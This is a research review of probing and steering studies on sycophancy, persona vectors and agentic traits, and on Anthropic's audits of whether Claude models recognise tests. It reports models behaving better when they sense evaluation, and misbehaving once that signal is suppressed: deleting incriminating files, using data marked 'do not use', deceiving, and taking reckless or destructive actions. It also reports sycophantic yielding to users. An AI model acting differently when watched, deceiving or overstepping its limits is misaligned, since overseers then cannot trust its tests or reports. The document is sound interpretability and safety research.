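The same two numbers would make the steering selective. When the user's claim is false, adding (1, −t) pushes the model to agree and to say something false, and both pushes favour the same reply. When the claim is true, the two pushes favour different replies and largely cancel. Sycophantic agreement may thus combine a general agreement signal with the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found. Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted Marks and Tegmark's datasets but leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

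The effects shrank on harder questions. On 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering changed this rate only to 45.3% in one direction and 52.7% in the other, even with a multiplier eight times as large as the strongest in the controlled tests.

Sycophancy can involve several directions even though a single coarse vector, such as the sycophancy trait vector, also changes behaviour. A difference in means computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it shifts them all. A re-test on praise is therefore weak evidence about whether a vector for yielding to wrong answers still works.

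Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same geometry in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, but did not steer the model. They recorded activations at the end of short prepared replies, so the result does not cover the chain of thought.

### Finding the sentence where a reasoning model yields

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, examined the chain of thought in Falcon-H1R-7B, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He used questions from a multiple-choice science exam, keeping those that each model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. Suggesting a wrong answer rarely swayed the models on its own, so he put each question at the end of a longer conversation in which the user shared worries or personal experiences. In one, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal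 waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates.

To find where a model yields, Duszenko used sentence resampling, with 20 continuations from each point in the chain:

importance = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with the sentence

If 16 of 20 continuations that start before a sentence are correct, and 5 of 20 that start after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one with −0.5 or less is a correct reasoning anchor. In the tsunami example, the anchor is a sentence that mentions the user's village. The model favours earthquakes and volcanoes by more than 200 to 1 just before the anchor, and the user's answer by about 11 to 1 just after it.

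He then trained logistic-regression probes on the activations at the end of each sentence. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. The text baseline is a classifier that uses only word frequencies. The comparison between this baseline and the probe uses a looser importance threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Probe, looser threshold | Text baseline, looser threshold | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at end of anchor |
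|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 84.6% | 91.9% | 76.7% | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 67.2% | 75.9% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 76.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 73.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 76.8% |

The probes beat the text baseline by a large margin only in the distilled Llama. At the stricter threshold of 0.5, they also beat it by 5.1 percentage points in Qwen 7B and 3.1 in Qwen 1.5B, but the text baseline still did better in Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines attention with another kind of layer, may store the signal somewhere his probe does not read.

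Even the gap in the distilled Llama may not come from information hidden from a reader. An activation at the end of a sentence can carry information from the whole conversation, while the text baseline may have seen only the sentence. A language model that read the full transcript up to that point would be a fairer baseline. Duszenko also does not say whether he kept all sentences from each chain together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If he did not, a probe could score well by recognising the chain a sentence came from.

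The anchor labels also look noisy. Along a chain, the importance values add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, which cannot exceed 1. A chain can therefore contain more than two sycophantic anchors only if accuracy recovers between them. In the distilled Llama, Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors but found strong anchors in only 87% of the 101 sycophantic chains and 13% of the 408 correct ones. That is about ten for each chain with strong anchors, so accuracy would have to fall and recover repeatedly. Some of his example anchors don't commit the model to an answer, such as a remark that bacteria live everywhere. Poor grading may be one cause, because the distilled Llama judged its own answers and saw at most 500 characters of each.

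### How early the signal appears

Duszenko describes the probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt as close to chance and concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. His figures support this for the distilled Llama, where the probe's margin over chance grows from 5 percentage points to 23. In the other three models, more than half of the final margin is present before reasoning starts.

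The comparison is also biased against the prompt. All sentences in a chain share one prompt, so a probe at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish an anchor from any other sentence in that chain. Predicting from the prompt whether the final answer will be sycophantic would test the claim directly. Ri and colleagues did this for refusal and found a strong signal.

Duszenko also trained a separate probe at each of 30 token positions closer to the anchor. Accuracy rose five to eight times faster over the last five tokens than over the first five. In one passage of the paper, the 30 tokens come before the anchor sentence, which would give a monitor some warning. In another, they lead up to the sentence's last token, which would mean the sharp rise happens while the model is already writing the sentence. A monitor could still act before the answer, since sycophantic anchors were most common 5–15%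 of the way through the chain.

Duszenko also predicted how strongly the model leaned towards the user's answer, which he measured as

ln(P(correct answer) / P(user's answer))

at the end of each sentence. A small neural network explained 74% of the variance in the distilled Llama, 58% in Falcon, 54% in Qwen 7B and 48% in Qwen 1.5B. A linear model, which can use only one direction, explained 46%, 14%, 21% and 28%. The strength of sycophancy is thus readable from the activations, but for the most part it does not lie along a single direction. A developer could also obtain the same quantity without a probe, by stopping the model after a sentence and comparing the probabilities of the two answers, which is how Duszenko got the values he trained on.

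Duszenko trained new probes in each model, on a label that exists only for models that write out their reasoning, so the study does not re-test a direction from earlier chat models. He read the activations but did not steer the models, so the results cannot show that a sycophancy direction controls what a reasoning model does. He describes MONICA, a system Hu and colleagues built in 2025, as going further because it computes a sycophancy score during reasoning and steers the model when the score passes a threshold. MONICA also uses newly trained probes, so it does not test whether an older vector transfers.

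### Sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answer

A model could reach the right answer in its reasoning and still give the wrong answer the user favours. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested for this in five models that reason about images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-Mini. They took questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure and added a message favouring a wrong answer. Some messages only stated that answer, while others claimed authority or said that other people agreed. Judge models scored the chain of thought and the final answer separately.

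The average sycophancy rate in answers ranged from 17% in Gemini 3 Flash to 60% in Mistral Small 4. Plainly stating the wrong answer generally induced the most sycophancy. Applying pressure after the model had already answered had no consistent effect. The rate rose from 40% to 51% in Claude but fell from 37% to 11% in Grok 4.2.

Sycophancy rates in the reasoning and the answers differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average in single exchanges and 0.8 after a second message. The same judges scored both parts, so a sycophantic answer may have made them more likely to judge the reasoning sycophantic too. But three of the researchers labelled 200 cases by hand and agreed closely with the judges. If the reasoning and answer match this often, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would catch most sycophantic answers in these models, and an activation probe would be worth using only if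 it did better.

To test whether the reasoning causes the answer, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, kept the user's message and asked only for an answer. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on mathematical problems, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

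The model may have recovered on the mathematical problems by copying the right answer from the correct chain, which probably contained or strongly implied it. The pathology result is stronger evidence because the model went against its own correct reasoning in about two-thirds of those cases, so the user's message must have influenced the answer by some route other than the chain. Yang and colleagues found that the written reasoning and the activations share control of refusal in a similar way. Islam and colleagues did not measure activations, so the internal route that sycophancy takes is unknown.

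None of these studies tests an agent. The longer conversations add user messages but no tools, whereas an agent often has a tool result that contradicts the user's belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues' honesty probes might flag an agent that defers to the user despite such a result, but their agent tests involved hidden side tasks rather than mistaken users.

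## Trait vectors in models that reason and act

Panickssery and colleagues built their sycophancy vector for Llama 2 from a large set of questions about sycophancy, and each other trait would have needed its own set. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated most of this work with a procedure that needs only a trait's name and a short description. They applied it to evil, sycophancy, hallucination, apathy, humour, optimism and impoliteness. Other groups have since tried it on models that reason or call tools.

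### From a description to a vector

A language model reads the description and writes pairs of instructions for the target model, one to show the trait and one not to show it. It also writes questions that could bring out the trait and a rubric for scoring the answers. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100. The vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean activation for answers that do not. Each answer's activation is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all the answer's tokens. Arditi and colleagues instead took the refusal direction from a single token before the reply.

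The choice of model to write the prompts for trait vectors makes little difference. In *PERSONA* (2026), a Llama 3 8B model averaged 9.60 on a personality test when steered with vectors based on prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 8.93 when the prompts came from a Qwen2.5 model with about a billion parameters.

The answers matter more, because the vector can represent only the version of the trait that the model produces. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted a model's evil answers by motive. Few of the answers involved harm in response to a challenge or in the name of a moral cause, so a vector built from them would mostly represent cruelty and harm as a means to an end. A sycophancy vector likewise mixes whatever forms of sycophancy the answers contain.

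### Monitoring, steering and screening data

Chen and colleagues worked with two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They monitored fine-tuning by measuring how far it moved a model's activations along a trait vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that this shift correlated strongly with how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait.

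Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3.6-27B. They fine-tuned it on batches of wrong answers to mathematics problems, ranging from slightly wrong to nonsensical. As the training answers got worse, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model's activations on 50 neutral questions also moved along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and further when the training answers were more wrong.

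Developers can steer with a trait vector by subtracting it while the model generates text, or by adding it during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Suppose a model scores 1 on a trait and the training text scores 5. If the vector supplies 3 points during fine-tuning, the weights only have to learn 1 more, and the model scores 2 once the vector is removed.

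*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods for sycophancy and hallucination in the same two chat models and in Qwen2.5-14B. Subtracting the vector from the original models brought trait scores below 6%. Answers stayed coherent except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where coherence fell to 40%. But the original scores were only 4–34%, so there was sometimes little to remove.

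The test of preventative steering was harder, because fine-tuning on examples of the trait had raised the scores to 89–100%. The table shows the results at the highest strength. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench after fine-tuning without and with the vector.

| Model | Trait | Trait score with the vector | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
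| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal far more than hallucination, possibly because a model told not to hallucinate often says it doesn't know, so the contrast includes declining to answer as well as accuracy. Joad and colleagues found that directions for requests beyond a model's abilities can also induce refusal. If the hallucination vector makes a model more likely to answer even when it should decline, the weights would learn less of that tendency when the vector is added during fine-tuning. Comparing the vector with the refusal direction, and repeating the training with a random vector, would test this. Each result comes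 from a single training run, but harmful answers fell in all three models.

The usual checks would have missed this side effect. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as Tang and colleagues changed the steering strength, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Results also differed between safety tests. The sycophancy vector did not change Qwen2.5-14B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, but it raised the model's compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest from 42% to 59%.

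Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to screen training data. Before fine-tuning, a developer runs each dataset through the model and measures how far the model's activations lie along vectors such as evil or hallucination. The developer treats a dataset with a high value as suspicious.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 12 facts about recent events. For each fact, they wrote one dataset in which the model was instructed to assert a false version and another that described a world in which the false version was true. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the instructed dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet the two datasets scored similarly on all eight trait vectors. Both scored higher than matched true datasets on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2% of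 the examples in any false dataset.

The vectors flagged false training data that the filters missed, but could not predict how much harm the data would do. They may still help to rank datasets that differ greatly in accuracy, since the scores also rose as the mathematics answers became more wrong.

### A map of 53 traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, by Zeng, Emami and Choi, applied the method to two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers tested 53 traits by adding each vector at several layers and strengths, and had GPT-OSS-20B score the answers. Two numbers determined a trait's label:

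B = average trait score without steering

Δ = average score at the highest strength − average score without steering

B and Δ are averages over the tested layers. A trait is "natural" if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10, so the model already shows it and steering adds little. It is "steerable" if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10. It is "intractable" if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if the procedure produces no usable vector. The table gives the number of traits with each label.

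| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | GPT-OSS-20B: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| Generic (19) | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4, plus evil (no vector) |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

The method clearly transfers to reasoning models for some traits. Adding the hyperbole vector raised the hyperbole score by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering also raised hallucination by 39 points in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy by 33 in GPT-OSS-20B. Both models tended to show desirable traits by default and undesirable ones only under steering. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged ten of the clinician traits undesirable, and neither model showed any of those ten by default.

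The labels do not reliably show whether a vector works. A trait with a baseline of 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural even if its vector works perfectly. Subtracting the vector would show whether it controls the trait, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Humour counts as natural in GPT-OSS-20B, which was humorous by default, although adding the humour vector lowered the model's humour score by 27 points instead of raising it.

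A trait can also be labelled "intractable" when its vector works at only one layer. If steering raises a score by 40 points at one layer and by nothing at four others, the average gain is 8 points and the trait counts as intractable. Arditi and colleagues would have kept the best layer instead of averaging. The best layer was usually 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in GPT-OSS-20B, so averaging over layers probably understates what the better vectors can do.

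The scoring may therefore explain part of the gap between 16 steerable generic traits and seven. The two models also differ in family, size and training, and GPT-OSS-20B judged its own answers. Zeng and colleagues compared its judgments with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a neutral third model and found similar trends, but only for three traits. They also limited each output to 1,000 tokens, so a long chain of thought could have left little or no room for an answer.

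Moving the threshold for B to 65 or 75 changed no labels. Moving the threshold for Δ to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels in each model and left the broad pattern intact. There was no control using a random vector of the same length. This matters most for traits such as hyperbole and hallucination, because a model disturbed by any vector may well exaggerate or invent things.

The researchers also steered Qwen3-8B with two generic vectors at once, for all 171 possible pairs. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone, so two vectors that work separately can fail together. All 40 pairs combined two steerable traits. This doesn't mean that vectors for natural traits combine better, because the model already shows those traits and can keep showing them even if their vectors contribute nothing.

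### Why "evil" produced no vector

When the system prompt contained the word "evil", GPT-OSS-20B refused to write the evil answers that the procedure needs, so there were no answers showing the trait to average.

This failure is evidence only about the model's behaviour, because a model can represent harmful intent, and recognise it in other people's text, while refusing to write an example. Zeng and colleagues later found a direction in the same model that raised its evil scores.

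For the four other intractable generic traits in GPT-OSS-20B, the procedure did produce vectors, but adding them barely raised the scores. This is better evidence against a usable direction than a failure to produce vectors, though still weak given the averaging over layers. Neither kind of failure shows that a monitor couldn't read the trait, since the study tested only whether vectors could steer the models.

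The method is least reliable for the harmful traits that matter most to an auditor. A model with better safety training will write fewer harmful examples, so more traits will look intractable. Honesty probes avoid this problem because the model only has to read prepared statements.

### Agentic traits in single answers

Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B both showed all nine agentic traits by default: resourcefulness, opportunism, awareness of context, adaptability, collaboration, autonomy, goal orientation, curiosity and ethical behaviour. Steering added little, with average gains of 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in GPT-OSS-20B.

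But the models called no tools. Zeng and colleagues asked them single questions about imaginary tasks, such as how to proceed when another agent has stopped because the instructions were unclear and the deadline is near. A model scores well if it describes a sensible plan, whether or not it would carry the plan out. Its answer can also display traits that conflict in practice. For example, a model can say it would both work independently and consult the user, but an agent with an unclear instruction has to choose between asking and acting.

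The result shows that these models describe themselves as capable, ethical agents. A trait vector built from such answers may mostly represent that way of talking.

### Saying and choosing in games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, compared a steered model's language with its choices. They extracted vectors for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen 2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, and had it play simple economic games. The model gave a decision with a short justification. Sun and Zhang had a judge model rate the response for the trait and recorded the decision separately.

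With altruism, the two measures mostly agreed. In the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give away, adding the vector at strength 3 raised the average gift from $15 to $55. The justifications also changed, with the word "utility" appearing 0.2 times per response without steering and 1.5 times when the researchers subtracted the vector at the same strength.

In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay another player who lost $100 because of the model. At steering strength 5, the altruism rating tripled but the payment rose by only 50%. Part of this gap may arise because a rating and a sum of money need not rise in proportion. Answers also became less coherent at high strengths.

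Forgiveness gave a clearer result. In the Trust Game, the model can send money to a partner who kept everything last time. The money triples before it reaches the partner, who decides how much to return. As steering towards forgiveness increased, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence in small steps and sent around $30.

Sending less money isn't necessarily unforgiving, because a large transfer could reflect optimism about profit. Without steering, the model had often talked about the possible return on its investment. Sun and Zhang saw the same reversal in a game where the model could pay $5 to fine a partner $15 for taking too much. Profit can't explain punishment there, because punishing only loses the model money. In that game, at least, the vector made the model sound more forgiving without making it act more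 forgiving.

The extraction method may be partly responsible. The judge rated whole responses for forgiveness, and the vector averages over all their tokens, most of which belong to the explanation rather than the decision. An agent's decision may similarly be a short tool call after pages of reasoning. Averaging over only the decision tokens, or sorting examples by the choice made, might give a vector that affects choices more.

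### Trait vectors in tool-calling runs

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested trait vectors in an agent running on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The agent had up to five turns for each of 50 tasks, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user a question. The study's 1,800 runs used tool results prepared in advance.

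Without steering, the model asked the user a question in 78% of its tool calls and called no tool in 38% of runs. In the audit, autonomy was a default trait in two other models. An agent can hesitate like this even if it writes confidently about taking initiative, but only testing both measures on the same model would show whether their results differ.

Yap built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Yap trained a linear probe on sparse autoencoder features to separate prompts meant to bring out a trait from prompts meant to suppress it, then converted the probe's weights into a residual stream direction. The table shows the tool calls in 50 runs for the vectors that worked best.

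| Vector added | Tool calls | Asking the user | Web search | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Autonomy | 111 | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Eagerness to use tools | 213 | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| Deference | 87 | 16% | 63% | 15% |

The autonomy vector cut the agent's questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per run and raised its other calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But the deference vector also made the agent ask less and act more, the opposite of what its name suggests. Yap measured deference by whether the agent asked the user anything, but had defined it partly as taking instructions literally and not challenging them, which may leave an agent with no reason to ask.

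All five vectors made the agent ask the user fewer questions, and Yap concludes that they mostly affect the same tendency, whether the agent acts alone or defers. The scoring makes this result look clearer than it is, because a run counts as autonomous if the agent never asks the user, even if it does nothing. The persistence and risk vectors scored higher on autonomy than the autonomy vector, but Yap found that they mainly suppressed questions without leading to other actions.

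The five vectors were also nearly at right angles to one another. Some were large enough to disturb the model considerably, so perhaps any vector of that size, even a random one, would stop this agent from asking questions. The rise in code execution under the autonomy vector is harder to explain that way, because the tool-use vector mostly produced web searches.

Reading and steering results also differed for the risk vector. Its probe explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels, and the tool-use probe 79.2% at the same layer. Steering with the tool-use vector increased tool calls, but steering with the risk vector did not make the agent bolder at any strength. The probes were trained on prompts written to sound bold or cautious, so the risk probe may have detected the wording of the request rather than the agent's own readiness to take risks.

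Steering the autonomy vector only at the prompt tokens had a detectable effect, but steering only at the tokens the agent wrote did not. Esakkiraja and colleagues similarly found that a probe could sometimes predict a model's choice to use a tool before it wrote any reasoning. With 50 runs per condition, Yap could have missed a small effect from steering only the agent's tokens. Steering at every token also had a larger effect than steering at the prompt alone, so steering during generation may add to the effect of steering the prompt.

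### Following trait vectors through a chain of thought

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, by Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, tracked eight problem-solving roles, rather than character traits, through written reasoning. The roles include an interpreter who restates the problem, a planner, a verifier, a monitor who checks progress and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They extracted a vector for each role using Chen and colleagues' method, then measured how far each token's activation lay along it. On average, the interpreter score was highest at the start of an answer and the arbiter score at the end, as expected if the vectors track the stages of reasoning.

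To test this, the researchers had another model label each paragraph with one role, then checked how high the vectors ranked that role. A paragraph scores 1 if the labelled role comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Random ranking averages 0.34. A tougher baseline always ranks the roles from most to least common. The last column gives accuracy on 504 multiple-choice questions without and with steering.

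| Model | Ranking by how common each role is | Ranking by the vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (chat) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 63.3% → 64.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 62.3% → 64.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 53.0% → 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 44.4% → 48.8% |

The vectors narrowly beat the tougher baseline in only two of the four models. One label per paragraph is a crude standard, since a paragraph can contain both planning and verification. The extraction method may also have weakened the result. In the reasoning models, Herrmann and colleagues extracted the vectors from text written after the reasoning, then applied them to the reasoning. A role may be represented differently there, just as a direction's meaning can depend on the persona a model has adopted.

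The role scores also helped to predict whether an answer would be correct, but they did not clearly outperform scores along eight random directions. So the activations contained information about correctness, but the roles were not needed to find it. The eight vectors overlapped too. The researchers counted how many independent directions they spanned with

r = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

where each σ² is the spread of the vectors along one of several perpendicular axes. Two axes with spreads of 3 and 1 give r = 16/10 = 1.6, and eight equally important axes would give 8. The result was between 1.9 and 3.7, so the eight named roles amounted to only two to four distinct directions.

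The researchers then steered the models towards or away from particular roles in the paragraphs where those roles had best predicted a correct answer. Accuracy rose in three models, but the gains of 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points amount to only 4 and 11 questions. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points in Phi-4-Reasoning, which is much too large a change to be chance.

The limit on output length may explain some of these changes. Generation stopped at 3,072 tokens, so steering that shortened the reasoning could raise accuracy by letting more answers finish, and steering that lengthened it could lower accuracy. In one published example, steering the distilled Qwen towards the arbiter role made it stop reasoning and commit to an answer. The same model's answers also tended to be wrong when the monitor score was still high at the last token, as expected if the reasoning was unfinished. Counting how many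 answers finished with and without steering would test this explanation, including for the drop in Phi-4-Reasoning.

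## Activation checks inside commercial frontier models

Outsiders cannot read or change the activations of a closed commercial model, so the studies described so far steered and probed open ones. Developers can do both with their own models. Anthropic has examined the activations of several Claude models for signs that they recognise a test, and Google DeepMind has built probes for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Neither line of work is about the refusal direction itself, but both use methods from the chat-model studies and some newer ones.

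A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. While training Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic noticed that the model increasingly wrote that it was being tested, and models that write this rarely go on to do harm. Discarding those runs would correct the scores only if the model always mentioned the test when it recognised one. Anthropic examined the model's activations to find out whether it did. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes this work as probably the first audit of its kind on a frontier model before release.

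### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one model snapshot taken during post-training. The autoencoder worked about equally well on the activations of other snapshots, so the researchers could use the same features to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. This fits the finding in the open Olmo models that later training left the direction for recognising a test almost unchanged.

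They then looked for the features that had grown most on tests of misconduct. They labelled the four that stood out "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". One test used synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt an agent to do something like delete evidence against itself. For this test, the researchers measured the features only on the prompt, so the growth could not come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, which may be how the model learned to spot them.

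On a sycophancy test, features for factual explanation grew during training, and the model also became less sycophantic. Anthropic did not steer with those features, so it is unknown whether they caused the change.

A second comparison needed only the scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

If Claude Sonnet 4 gives a token a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, then α = 1 adds the difference of 2 once more, raising the score to 5. Exaggerating the difference between the two models produced more and earlier remarks about being in a test. In one example, the amplified model called the scenario a test although the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5's output scores therefore favored such remarks even when its text contained none.

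### Suppressing the signs of a test

For the main experiment, Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four came from the chat-era method of subtracting activations, but each used a single pair of prompts instead of averages over many. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". None of the 14 vectors came from an earlier model.

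The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token. The table shows how often the model took a misaligned action, such as deleting the evidence.

| Test | Runs that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, signs of a test suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
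| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced mentions of a test, but most led to misaligned actions in 5% of runs or fewer. An increase from zero to one in 100 runs is weak evidence of an effect, since a model with a true rate of 1% would show no misaligned actions in 100 runs about a third of the time. An increase to eight or nine is unlikely to be due to chance.

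Anthropic also ran a control that many of the open-model studies lack, steering with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of a test less than the chosen ones did and caused no misaligned actions. The control does not cover the four vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied. One of these, which contrasts a test with an ordinary conversation, produced the most striking published example. The unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With the vector suppressed, the model deleted them after doing its routine work. This suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. But the steered model also skipped its usual discussion of whether to delete the files, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have made it reason worse.

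Even under the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of runs. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some, but not all, of the improvement between the two models. However, Anthropic steered only Sonnet 4.5 in this comparison. It expects other Claude models to be sensitive to tests too, so suppression might also have raised Sonnet 4's rate.

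The researchers then suppressed the vectors during longer audits, in which another model plays the user and supplies the results of tool calls. They used 50 audit scenarios and weaker steering. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of misconduct more than steering with random features did. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the rules. The card's text does not quantify these increases. The added misconduct was mostly going along with harmful instructions, not pursuing harmful goals of the model's own.

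That pattern has another possible explanation. A feature for suspicious content may help a model recognise real wrongdoing as well as staged wrongdoing. Suppressing it would then make the model easier to misuse everywhere, and the experiment would provide little evidence of how much better the model behaves in tests than in real use. Steering the model on harmful requests it believes are real would help distinguish the two explanations. If misconduct rose just as much on those requests, the vector would be affecting more than the model's ability to recognise a test.

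The features were much weaker as predictors. Anthropic took 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier snapshot, because the finished model mentioned tests so often that too few runs without such mentions remained. Among the runs that did not mention a test, the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. For refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, reading worked better than steering.

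Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the steering. The company tuned the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effects that left the output coherent, and it excluded garbled transcripts without reporting how many. It also didn't say whether the model's extended reasoning mode was on, so it is unclear whether the result concerns a model that reasons at length before acting. Some outside researchers have turned to models whose internals they can access. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes a project that trains models to behave differently in tests, so that researchers know in advance what the steering should uncover.

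### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describe modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests. Anthropic again raised the alternative explanation that the model may use its sense of being tested to recognise misuse, including in real conversations. Steering also made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but by at least some measures it had little effect on whether the model recognised them without saying so. If so, the rise in misconduct may understate what would happen if the model believed the situation was real.

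The April 2026 result for Opus 4.7 is more worrying. The website allthings.how reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the matter before release. It gives no figure for the increase. At Anthropic's request, another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and listed the results on recognising tests among the open questions.

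In Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic looked for more than signs of a test. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, with features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", among others. To decide which features mattered for a particular output, Anthropic used gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger. The autoencoder is a newer tool than the difference in means. It lets the researcher search for whichever features are active when the model misbehaves, rather than choose a trait in advance and collect examples of it. Interpreting those features then depends on their labels. A feature labelled "guilt and shame" may respond to text about guilt without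 showing anything about how the model regards its own action.

The same caution applies to Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. A monitor could use a representation of wrongdoing even if the model did not act on it. But any model that understands the rules it has just read would be expected to have such a representation, so it is weak evidence about motive.

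Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. These results are compatible because a model need not act on everything it represents.

By the second half of 2026, Anthropic was scoring individual audit transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made. A critique titled *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts reached this score for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2.

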